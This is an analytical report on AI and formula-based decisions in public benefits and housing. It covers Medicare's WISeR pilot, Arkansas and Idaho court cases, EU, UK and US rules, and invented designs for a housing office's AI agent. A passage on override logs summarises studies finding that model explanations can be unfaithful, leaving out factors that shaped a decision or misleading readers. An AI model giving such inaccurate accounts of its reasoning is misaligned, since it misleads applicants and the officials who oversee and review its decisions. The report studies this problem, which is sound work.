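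The coverage rules are public, but much less is known publicly about how the companies apply them. Before the trial began, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) noted that CMS had not made clear whether companies must disclose their software's logic or give meaningful explanations for refusals. Some information became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the government. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. EFF considers these records evidence of widespread delays and harm to patients. It released more records in October.

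The October records include letters from CMS to its contractors, and Hanson's account of them suggests that several companies failed even to tell people the result. In February, 459 New Jersey cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had three days to issue a first decision. CMS learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. In Washington state, CMS had complaints about blank or incomplete letters and questioned the pattern of refusals there. The Arizona company replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Even if that is true, a doctor who gets no reasons can't tell what evidence to add before trying again.

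Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the trial states had 15% fewer epidural injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The study counted treatments, not refusals, so some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped proposing these treatments.

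The public reaction has been mostly hostile, but much of it concerns delay and paperwork. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because nobody had warned him that he needed approval. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks in total were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Patients would resent this whoever made the decisions, so their complaints are weak evidence of what they think of AI judgement. In July the Senate voted along party lines to keep the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, and the temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December.

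The trial also led to a dispute over what counts as changing a rule. CMS said in its notice announcing WISeR that coverage would stay the same, and the health department, which includes CMS, later argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO, Congress's audit office, disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) and concluded that the department should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. Medicare's usual claims processors now pay or refuse a claim according to the company's decision, so the new procedure could change the outcome even under the same written criteria.

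### Recommendations and drafts elsewhere

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI program called Diella as a minister and said it would take over public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts. Diella does not yet award contracts. In a speech reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions, and that the government was only then ready to start building the new system. Diella would gather firms' documents from more than 40 public registers, and developers were preparing it to help write specifications and evaluate bids.

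The timetable is unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister aims to introduce AI by autumn of the following year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, says it will start within the autumn.

Critics have mostly attacked the people behind Diella, and a program that takes no bribes would not ease their suspicions about its makers. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called it a smokescreen for embezzlement. 24 Orë, in *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, cited a report by the investigative network OCCRP that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders.

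Benefits offices use language models mainly to assist staff. In 2024, Nevada approved a contract for a Google model to read transcripts of unemployment benefit appeal hearings and recommend rulings for a human referee to review. A legal aid group objected that this would save time only if the reviews were cursory. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions has used AI to read incoming letters and pick out those from people who seem vulnerable, so that staff see them sooner. Social workers in many councils use tools that draft case notes from the audio of their interviews. These British tools don't decide who gets help, but Evans could lose a flat if a draft left out her reason for leaving home.

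Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion around an organisation instead of removing it. For example, a Spanish system alerts civil servants in Valencia to irregularities in public purchasing, but they can ignore the alerts. They add that auditors find it harder to apply one standard when officials tailor each decision to its circumstances. The paper is mostly conceptual, but the WISeR trial fits its main claim, because judgement moved from doctors to contractors.

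### Two home-care formulas in court

The most useful American court cases involve formulas much simpler than a language model. Through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, the nurses who assessed each person set the weekly hours using their own judgement. The state then introduced a formula that used the answers to the nurses' questions to assign each person a level of care with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why.

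Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the formula in *Ledgerwood*, a state court case, arguing that officials had not properly disclosed the change when they invited public comment on new programme rules. A judge temporarily stopped the state from using the formula on the people who had sued, and the state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the state had adopted the formula unlawfully. Arkansas brought in a different assessment the following year. Meanwhile, lawyers and experts examining the system had found that the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, which had reduced some people's hours.

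Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, recipients asked how the state had calculated them, and officials replied that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho challenged the cuts in federal court in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The court blocked them because the state's letters to recipients did not give adequate reasons, and an appeals court agreed in 2015.

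Once the plaintiffs had the formula, their experts tested it and found that the state had built it from a small set of unreliable records, after throwing out about two-thirds of the original data. In 2016 the court ruled that using the formula violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It required the state to test the formula regularly, explain budgets better and make sure recipients had suitable help with appeals. In a settlement the next year, Idaho agreed to develop a new method with recipients' involvement.

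The Arkansas ruling was about how officials had adopted the formula, and the Idaho rulings were about secrecy, poor reasons and unreliable results. Neither court held that a formula may never replace individual judgement. Both formulas gave consistent answers, but the courts still ruled against them. The consistency helped the challengers, because an expert could enter the same facts again and find the fault.

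These people were also losing help they already received. Due process protects benefits people already have more clearly than a place they hope to get, so an American applicant still waiting for a flat may have a weaker claim.

### European and British duties

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's introductory text mentions housing assistance, and a separate entry covers school admissions. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a new regulation postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for this group of systems as 2 December 2027.

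| Articles of the AI Act | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 and 26 | The system must log its operation automatically, and the public body must keep the logs for at least six months |
| 14 and 26 | Trained people with the necessary authority must oversee the system and be able to disregard or reverse its output |
| 26 | The public body must tell people that the system is making, or helping to make, a decision about them |
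| 27 | Before using the system, the public body must assess how it could affect fundamental rights |
| 86 | The public body must give an affected person a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The duty to assess effects on rights, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*, also covers private firms that provide public services. The assessment must describe who the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, and how people will oversee it and handle complaints. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. As passed in 2024, the Act gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

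A system is exempt from most of these duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A tool that put applicants' documents in date order might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or circumstances. It would therefore not cover an agent that assessed how much danger Evans was in.

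An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Since May 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need the last exception.

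A council can't avoid Article 22 by calling its agent an adviser. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply if housing officers almost always accepted an agent's recommendation. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. Such an explanation resembles the reasons that raised fairness ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment.

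Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A British council could therefore automate a decision about Castillo's overcrowded room more easily than one about Dunne's disability.

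### American federal rules

A memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 sets out the main federal rules on government AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce safeguards for such systems. They must test each system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People affected should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

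The memorandum dropped an earlier requirement to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. It also applies only to federal agencies, but cities, states and local organisations run most of the country's school admissions and homelessness services. Due process and state law matter more for those bodies.

### What the law asks of a model that weighs each case

The first obstacle for an AI agent can be a lack of legal authority to decide. English housing law requires a council to have a scheme for setting priorities, make it available to the public and allocate homes only according to it. An agent that assessed five households afresh and chose Evans because she was in danger would be acting outside the scheme unless the scheme allowed such exceptions. A points table fits this duty easily because the council has chosen the weights. A 1998 law expressly lets a computer make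 decisions on some British welfare benefits if an official is responsible for its operation, but it does not cover council housing. To let companies review Medicare requests, CMS had to waive provisions that might have restricted who could review them.

A rigid score can also conflict with the law. Under a long-standing principle of English public law, an official given discretion by Parliament may follow a policy but must be willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A program that only added up points could not listen, so an official would have to. An AI agent could at least read Evans's letter and ask her questions, which would also help the council meet its duty to let people comment on automated decisions.

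**Notice** has to cover changes to the method as well as individual results. If a council doubles the points for a disability, it has changed its rule and can announce the new table. But an agent's priorities might change when a supplier updates the model, even if nobody edits the council's instructions. Courts have not settled whether such an update counts as a new rule. GAO's reasoning about WISeR suggests that it might in some cases, because GAO considered whether the new procedure could affect outcomes, not only whether the criteria had changed.

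A fixed score also makes it easier to give reasons, because Evans can check her points. With an agent, the council could change one fact in her file and run the agent again to see whether the result changed. But some models have given different answers to the same file, so a different result might not be due to the changed fact. The agent's letter would meet the duty to give reasons only if it described the real grounds for the decision.

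The record of a points-based decision can be short, since anyone with the applicant's entries and the points table can recalculate the total. To reconstruct an AI agent's decision, the council would need the file as it stood that day, the agent's instructions, the model version, and every message and document the agent used. The logs required by the AI Act should preserve some of this, but even with a complete log, the council may not be able to tell why the agent chose one household over another.

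Reviewers also have more work to do. Someone checking a score can confirm the facts and add up the points in minutes. An official who properly reviews an agent's overall judgement has to read the whole case and form an independent view, which takes up much of the time the agent saved. An official who reads only the agent's summary will finish sooner, but a court might not accept that as meaningful involvement. Because the flats are scarce, an official who reviews Evans's refusal also has to read Brandt's file.

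## Ways to limit and check an AI agent's discretion

A housing office that may lawfully use an AI agent still has to decide how much to leave to it. The agent could just collect evidence, or it could choose every household, and there are several options in between.

### One housing office, five designs

The office and figures in this example are invented. Each month the office has 100 households waiting and 20 flats to let, and it uses the council's points table. Twelve households have more than 25 points and 24 have between 15 and 25. Brandt, with 21 points, is 20th on the list, and Evans, with 20, is 21st. If the office allows overrides, it allows two a month. Evans doesn't get a flat under any of the designs, but what she can contest depends on the design.

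| Design | Who sets the priorities | What the office publishes | What Evans can contest | Flats that depend on the agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gathers facts and the points table ranks | The council | The table and the month's cutoff | The facts in her file and the sum | 0 |
| The agent ranks households within a band | The council between bands, the agent inside them | The bands and the agent's instructions | The facts, her band and the agent's reasons | 8 |
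| The agent proposes up to two overrides | The council, except in the two cases | The table and a log of overrides with reasons | The facts, the sum and the comparison with the two cases | 2 |
| The agent decides and an official reviews | The agent, within its instructions | The instructions and the review procedure | The whole judgement, if she can find a fault in it | 20 |
| The agent ranks within a band and close cases go to a lottery | The council and the agent, with chance settling close cases | The bands, the test for a close case and the draw | The facts, her place outside the clear winners and the draw | 5, with 3 more going by lot |

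### Gathering facts for a published table

When the agent only gathers facts, it reads documents, asks for missing ones and fills in the entries, and ordinary software adds up the points. Language models can also help write that software. In the experiments in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the models turned benefits policy into code more successfully when the policy's logic was simple, as it is in a points table.

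Suppose the agent gives Evans 20 points for having no home but never asks about her injured back, which would have earned her another 10 points and a flat. Her refusal letter correctly says that she missed by one point. She can correct the mistake only if she knows that an injury may count as a disability, so the office would have to publish its definitions and show her the entries behind her total.

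Staff could check the entries, which seems to work when the questions are narrow. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings against fixed requirements. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI tool and spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

Deciding whether a friend's sofa counts as a home is harder because somebody has to interpret a definition. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions of this kind about food stamps. Without help, the caseworkers got 49% right. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76%. The researchers also prepared wrong suggestions for some of the questions. On these questions, caseworkers got 38% right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and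 about 19% with a wrong one. On the few easy questions in that group, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%.

The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They were answering multiple-choice questions without their usual manuals or search engines, so they might catch more mistakes at work. Still, the office should not rely on them to notice a plausible wrong entry. Evans is better placed to catch the one about her back because she knows about her condition.

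### Judging within a band, and drawing lots

In the band design, the 12 households with the most points get flats, and the agent ranks the next 24 for the remaining eight flats. It cannot put Evans ahead of Castillo, who has 35 points, but it can consider the danger Evans is in. In this case it ranks Evans ninth of the 24, one place short of a flat.

Inside the band, the agent's priorities replace the council's, and the comparisons are hard because the band is designed to group similar households. Pokharel and colleagues cite research in which language models contradicted themselves more often when the options were close in quality. Evans's exact place may therefore depend on how the ranking method happens to resolve any contradictions.

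The office could use this instability to decide when to draw lots. Suppose it runs the ranking ten times. Five households rank in the top eight every time, 13 never do, and six, including Evans, do in only some runs. The five get flats, and the six draw lots for the remaining three flats. Evans has an even chance and loses, but she can check the draw, and nobody has told her that Brandt deserved the flat more.

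Repeating the ranking does not expose a bias that is the same every time, so if the agent gives no weight to violence, Evans might never reach the draw. The public also might not accept a draw, since survey respondents disliked lotteries, and people might suspect that the office was using chance to avoid a decision.

### Exceptions and the reasons for them

A cap of two overrides limits the harm the agent can do, because at least 18 of the 20 flats are still allocated by points. The cap also means a strong case can lose because of the month it arrives in, as the model of override budgets showed.

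Suppose the agent proposes a man with terminal cancer and a family whose ceiling has collapsed, and an official approves both. Brandt and the household just above him lose their flats. Evans, still refused, reads the log and argues that her danger is as urgent as a collapsed ceiling, but the log does not show whether the agent considered her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI assurance in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. An official who sees only the two proposals cannot notice a third that the agent failed to make. The office could ask for a list of the strongest cases the agent passed over and have staff read a random sample of the other files.

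The log is also useful only if the reasons it records are the ones that influenced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence it. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and strongly favours the woman. An explanation that mentioned only her problem-solving would be incomplete if her age or sex had also made a difference.

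Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this reasoning generally more faithful than that of earlier models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models could appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations, on average, help others predict its behaviour. But about 7% of explanations from the leading models it tested, and about 15% from two small ones, misled every program that used them to make a prediction. The main cause seemed to be difficulty in putting the reasoning into words, and there was little sign that the explanations hid social bias. If the 7% rate carried over to housing, which is uncertain, about six of the office's 80 monthly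 refusal letters would be seriously misleading.

An office can test a reason the agent gives by running the agent with and without that fact. It could run the agent 20 times with the collapsed ceiling in the family's file and 20 times without it. If the agent proposes the family equally often either way, the ceiling was probably not the reason. A factor the agent leaves out of its explanation is harder to find, because the office has to guess what it might be before it can remove it.

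Even a true reason for a refusal may be useless to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found that explanations of refusals could fail even when the rules behind them were fully open to inspection. One difficulty is that a refusal may have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. If the office tells Evans that her friend's letter was unsigned, she may get it signed and then learn that she also lacks proof of a local connection.

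Letters can also differ in quality, which a check that compared only the decisions would miss. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified job applicants whom a system rejects. The one with a stereotypically white man's name gets advice on what experience to gain, while the one with a Black woman's name gets a single dismissive sentence.

### Deciding under human review

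Suppose the agent weighs all 100 files, recommends 20 households and ranks Evans 23rd, and an official reads its summary and confirms the list. Laws and policies often rely on this kind of human review. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that most evidence showed people could not carry out the oversight the policies required.

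People sometimes defer to a machine when it is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule machines that are right. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Training reduced deference but did not eliminate it, and explanations could make people trust wrong recommendations more.

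Green also argued that review shifts the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the housing office, the official who confirmed Evans's refusal could take the blame for priorities that a supplier and a senior manager had chosen. Green recommended improving or abandoning algorithms that need frequent overrides.

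In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some participants had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned the second group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, which gave them a financial reason to ignore the warning, though officials with targets to meet may have similar reasons. In interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

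Reviewers also differ. In American bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events. Albright found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others.

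The strongest evidence on the other side comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where social workers could investigate only some of the families reported to them. For a random set of families, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal into foster care, and they were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in that group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done, but the trial did not test this directly because it had no group in which the algorithm decided.

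Differences in what the people knew help reconcile the two bodies of evidence. The child protection workers had a new report about the family, while the score came from past records. They discussed each case in teams of about five and made the decision themselves. The better bail judges also seem to have known something the algorithm did not. An official who reads only the agent's summary of Evans's file knows less than the agent and has little to add. Interviewing Evans again would give the official new information, but the office could hardly interview all 80 refused households each month.

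How an office presents the agent's work could also help. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to identify the legal provision that applied to online content. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the options, raised their accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with a conventional recommendation and explanation. Green reports that people also do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people corrected an AI less often when a correction took extra effort. An office therefore encourages officials to confirm the agent's decision if confirming takes one click but changing it requires a page of justification.

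A more accurate agent may make reviewers less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of this research uses artificial tasks. A fixed score is also easier to check than an agent that has chosen which documents to request.

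### The same model in every office

Suppose Evans applies to three councils, and in each one an officer has a one in five chance of missing the danger she is in. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. Now suppose all three councils use the same model with the same instructions, and it always misses the danger for one in five applicants like her. Each council makes as many mistakes as before, but all three now miss the danger for the same fifth of these applicants.

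An average error rate would not reveal this difference. Pokharel and colleagues similarly argue that contradictory rankings become morally significant when one system's decisions apply at scale, even if every demographic group does equally well on average. The calculation exaggerates the contrast, because human officers share training and prejudices, and many applicants can apply to only one council. But appeals would also offer less protection if the reviewing body used the same model.

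Once someone finds a shared error, they can correct it everywhere at once. Outside doctors found the faults in the British liver formula partly because it was the same for every patient. To find such faults in an agent, councils would need to pool their records. Each council could also have staff decide a few randomly chosen cases without seeing the agent's answer.

### What staff want to hand over

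*Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social service practitioners, found that many wanted help with paperwork, such as turning rough notes into formal reports. Some also wanted drafts of assessments, which fit a client's information into a professional framework. One thought a tool could suggest many interventions and let the worker choose among them.

Goldsmith and Yang describe practice in two Swedish municipalities that fits these wishes fairly well. Software suggests decisions on routine applications for social assistance, and caseworkers take over when the data are inconsistent or a client's situation calls for judgement. In Mölndal this left them more time for clients, and in Malmö it allowed more frequent follow-up meetings. Caseworkers also helped develop the software.

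Staff are warier of tools that they do not understand or that watch them. Judges in Pennsylvania often disregarded a risk score because they were unsure how it worked. In Brazil, commanders began to track environmental police officers through GPS and digital dashboards, and such monitoring can reduce officers' trust in the technology. A tool can also encourage habits that its designers did not want. Swiss employment advisers who saw a score for each client's job prospects tended to put easier clients first, much as Lipsky would have predicted. None of these workers were dividing a fixed number of homes, and housing staff might be more willing to put some of the blame for refusals on a machine.

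### The case for wider discretion

Goldsmith and Yang think AI can ease the conflict between discretion and accountability. They build on Goldsmith and Crawford's 2014 idea of "accountable discretion", which holds that good data can let public employees use more judgement without weakening democratic control. A social worker might ask an AI to go through a family's history, old case notes and the help available before choosing what to do. Managers could use a record of each decision to spot departures from policy quickly. The proposal is plausible, but the diagram showing AI increasing both discretion and accountability illustrates the idea without testing it.

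The argument applies to agents as well as to the staff who use them. People have traditionally defended human judgement on the grounds that important facts are missing from the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives this reason for leaving some decisions to judges. Evans's reason for leaving home is missing from the points table, but it is in her letter, and an agent can read all 100 letters without the pressure of a queue. People may also use less information in their judgements than defenders of human judgement suppose. The same paper describes a British study in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately modelled judges' bail decisions.

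An office can also rerun an agent's decisions if it has kept the files and the model version. It could change the name on Evans's application, remove her friend's letter or try new instructions on last month's 100 households before adopting them. A housing officer asked to decide the same case 20 times would remember it. Razeghi wants AI systems to record why they put one principle ahead of another, as judges do in their opinions, so that outsiders can review the choice. Reruns would help to test whether that record was accurate.

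Rigid rules also do harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody has made a mistake. Goldsmith and Yang mention mandatory arrest policies, which make police officers more predictable even when the arrests have bad results. Under the points table, Evans misses out by one point every month that the cutoff stays at 21 and her score at 20, however dangerous her position becomes. An agent with two overrides or a band to rank could at least respond to the danger.

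Before relying on the agent, an office could partly test whether it chooses better than the points table. For a year, the office could allocate flats by the table while the agent recorded whom it would have chosen. The office would then track what happened to the households it refused. If those the agent would have housed came to more harm than others with similar points, the agent had identified a risk that the table missed. This would not show how much a flat would have helped them, and households in Evans's position would suffer during the trial unless staff could still make exceptions.
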